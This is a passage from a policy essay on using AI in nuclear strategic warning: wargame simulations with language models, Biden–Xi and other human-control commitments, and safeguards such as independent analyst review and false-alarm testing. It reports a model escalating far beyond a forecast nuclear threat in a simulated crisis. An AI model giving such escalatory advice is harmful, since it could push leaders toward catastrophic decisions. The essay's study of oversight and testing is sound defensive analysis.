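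In one scenario, Payne told the models that their intelligence agencies had high confidence that the opponent was preparing a nuclear strike, and that whoever struck first would probably survive. He gave them this warning as a premise, with no indicators to assess. In one of these games, Claude still reasoned that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it chose to de-escalate.

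The models' forecasts are the closest thing to a test of warning in these games. Depending on the model, 6 to 11 percent of forecasts were at least 200 points too low. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real move toward a strategic strike. GPT-5.2 then went much further than the nuclear threat Gemini had forecast, a mistake similar to one Israeli analysts made in 1973.

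These games show that some models could give dangerous advice once they accept that an attack is coming, but not how often a model would raise a false alarm. To measure that, researchers would have to give models a mix of threatening and harmless signs, then ask for a probability of attack and a recommended alert level.

### Do promises of human control cover alerts?

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a "valuable first step". Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, calls it "low-hanging fruit" because national leaders were unlikely to hand that decision to a computer anyway.

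Their statement does not cover alerts, because raising the alert level is not a decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep the promise and still let software recommend alerts, or even order them. In the 1970s, a technical fault sent an automatic alert order to about thirty Soviet command centers.

In 2022 France, Britain and the United States had made a broader promise to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Strategic warning could count as "informing" such a decision, though a government could argue that an alert comes too early in a crisis to qualify. Shanahan notes that the State Department put similar wording into a draft declaration on military AI, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

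SIPRI found in 2025 that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly promised human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Su and colleagues point out that governments have not yet defined which actions humans must oversee.

American law has the same gap. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, enacted in December 2024, says AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. That wording covers the use of the weapons but not their readiness.

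A promise that humans would always be involved in military decisions made with AI would go further. Taken literally, it would cover raising an alert, since that is a military decision. But governments would still have to agree on what "involved" meant.

Even a clear promise to keep a human involved in alert decisions might change little, because an official who approves every alert the software recommends is still involved. Ford cites press reports about Project Maven, the Pentagon's system for identifying targets, in which operators agreed with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." He says he can't judge from outside whether the criticism is fair. For alerts, whether the official has the time, evidence and confidence to say no matters more than whether one is involved.

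### The case for using AI more widely

Peters agrees that humans should make the decisions, but he wants the Pentagon to use AI to predict how adversaries would react to American strikes. If AI systems can do this better than people, he argues, "it's irresponsible not to use them." He also mentions the 95 percent figure from the simulations.

His argument is about strike options, but it may work better for alerts, because leaders can reverse an alert if the forecast was wrong and they badly need to know how a rival will interpret it. Nixon's 1969 alert left no visible impression on Soviet leaders, and in 1973 Kissinger's colleagues sent a message about Watergate to people who barely knew what it was. A model that predicted either problem would have been useful.

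Ford makes the related point that AI should be compared with what leaders have now. A president who hears that missiles are on the way has a few minutes and a limited set of prepared options, so good software might leave more room for judgment. This argument is less persuasive for strategic warning, when leaders usually have time to consult human experts.

Peters's argument depends on an unproven condition. AI has nearly matched the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but nobody has shown that it can predict how leaders will behave in a nuclear crisis. Ford doubts that anyone can automate deterrence and escalation management at all, because they depend so much on leaders' emotions and values. These doubts are a reason to ask the software what leaders may have overlooked, such as a harmless explanation for a convoy, before asking it whether to raise the alert.

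### Which safeguards would help?

The simplest safeguard is to have analysts judge the evidence before they see the software's score. In the earlier example, the software gave 365 false warnings a century. If analysts working independently rejected 95 percent of them, about 18 would reach the country's leaders. If the analysts saw the score first and deferred to it so often that they rejected only half, about 183 would reach them. But independent review takes time, and analysts might sometimes reject a real warning.

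Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. When an assessment informs a decision about an alert, they should also give leaders a range instead of a single score, the main evidence, and what would change the estimate.

The Federation recommends testing for false alarms, for manipulation, and for how well people and software work together under realistic conditions. Past crises such as those of 1962 and 1983 would be useful for testing false alarms, because they produced many frightening signs but ended without an attack. But there are few such cases, and a language model's training data may already include their outcomes.

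Testing on ordinary days is easier but slow. If software gives no false warnings in *n* independent scores, testers can be about 95 percent confident that its false-alarm rate is below 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take 3,000 scores, or about ten months of scoring ten rivalries daily. Showing that it is below 0.01 percent would take 30,000 scores, or more than eight years. In practice it would take longer, because one day's score is not independent of the next, and developers would surely change the software in the meantime.

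The Federation also worries that software introduced for one job will gradually be put to more dangerous uses. A program that sorts satellite pictures might come to be used to rank threats, and later to recommend alert levels. The Federation proposes new testing and official approval before any such change.

Rivals could help each other by giving notice of exercises, large movements of missiles and perhaps precautionary alerts. American and Russian analysts lost some of this information when New START's notifications stopped. An attacker could abuse such notices by announcing a fake exercise, so a notice should lower the warning score only if satellites show forces doing what it described.

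Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states discuss which features of AI systems they find destabilizing. A good first topic would be software that counts a rival's alert as evidence of attack without checking whether the rival was responding to one's own alert. Governments could discuss this feature without revealing what their sensors can detect.
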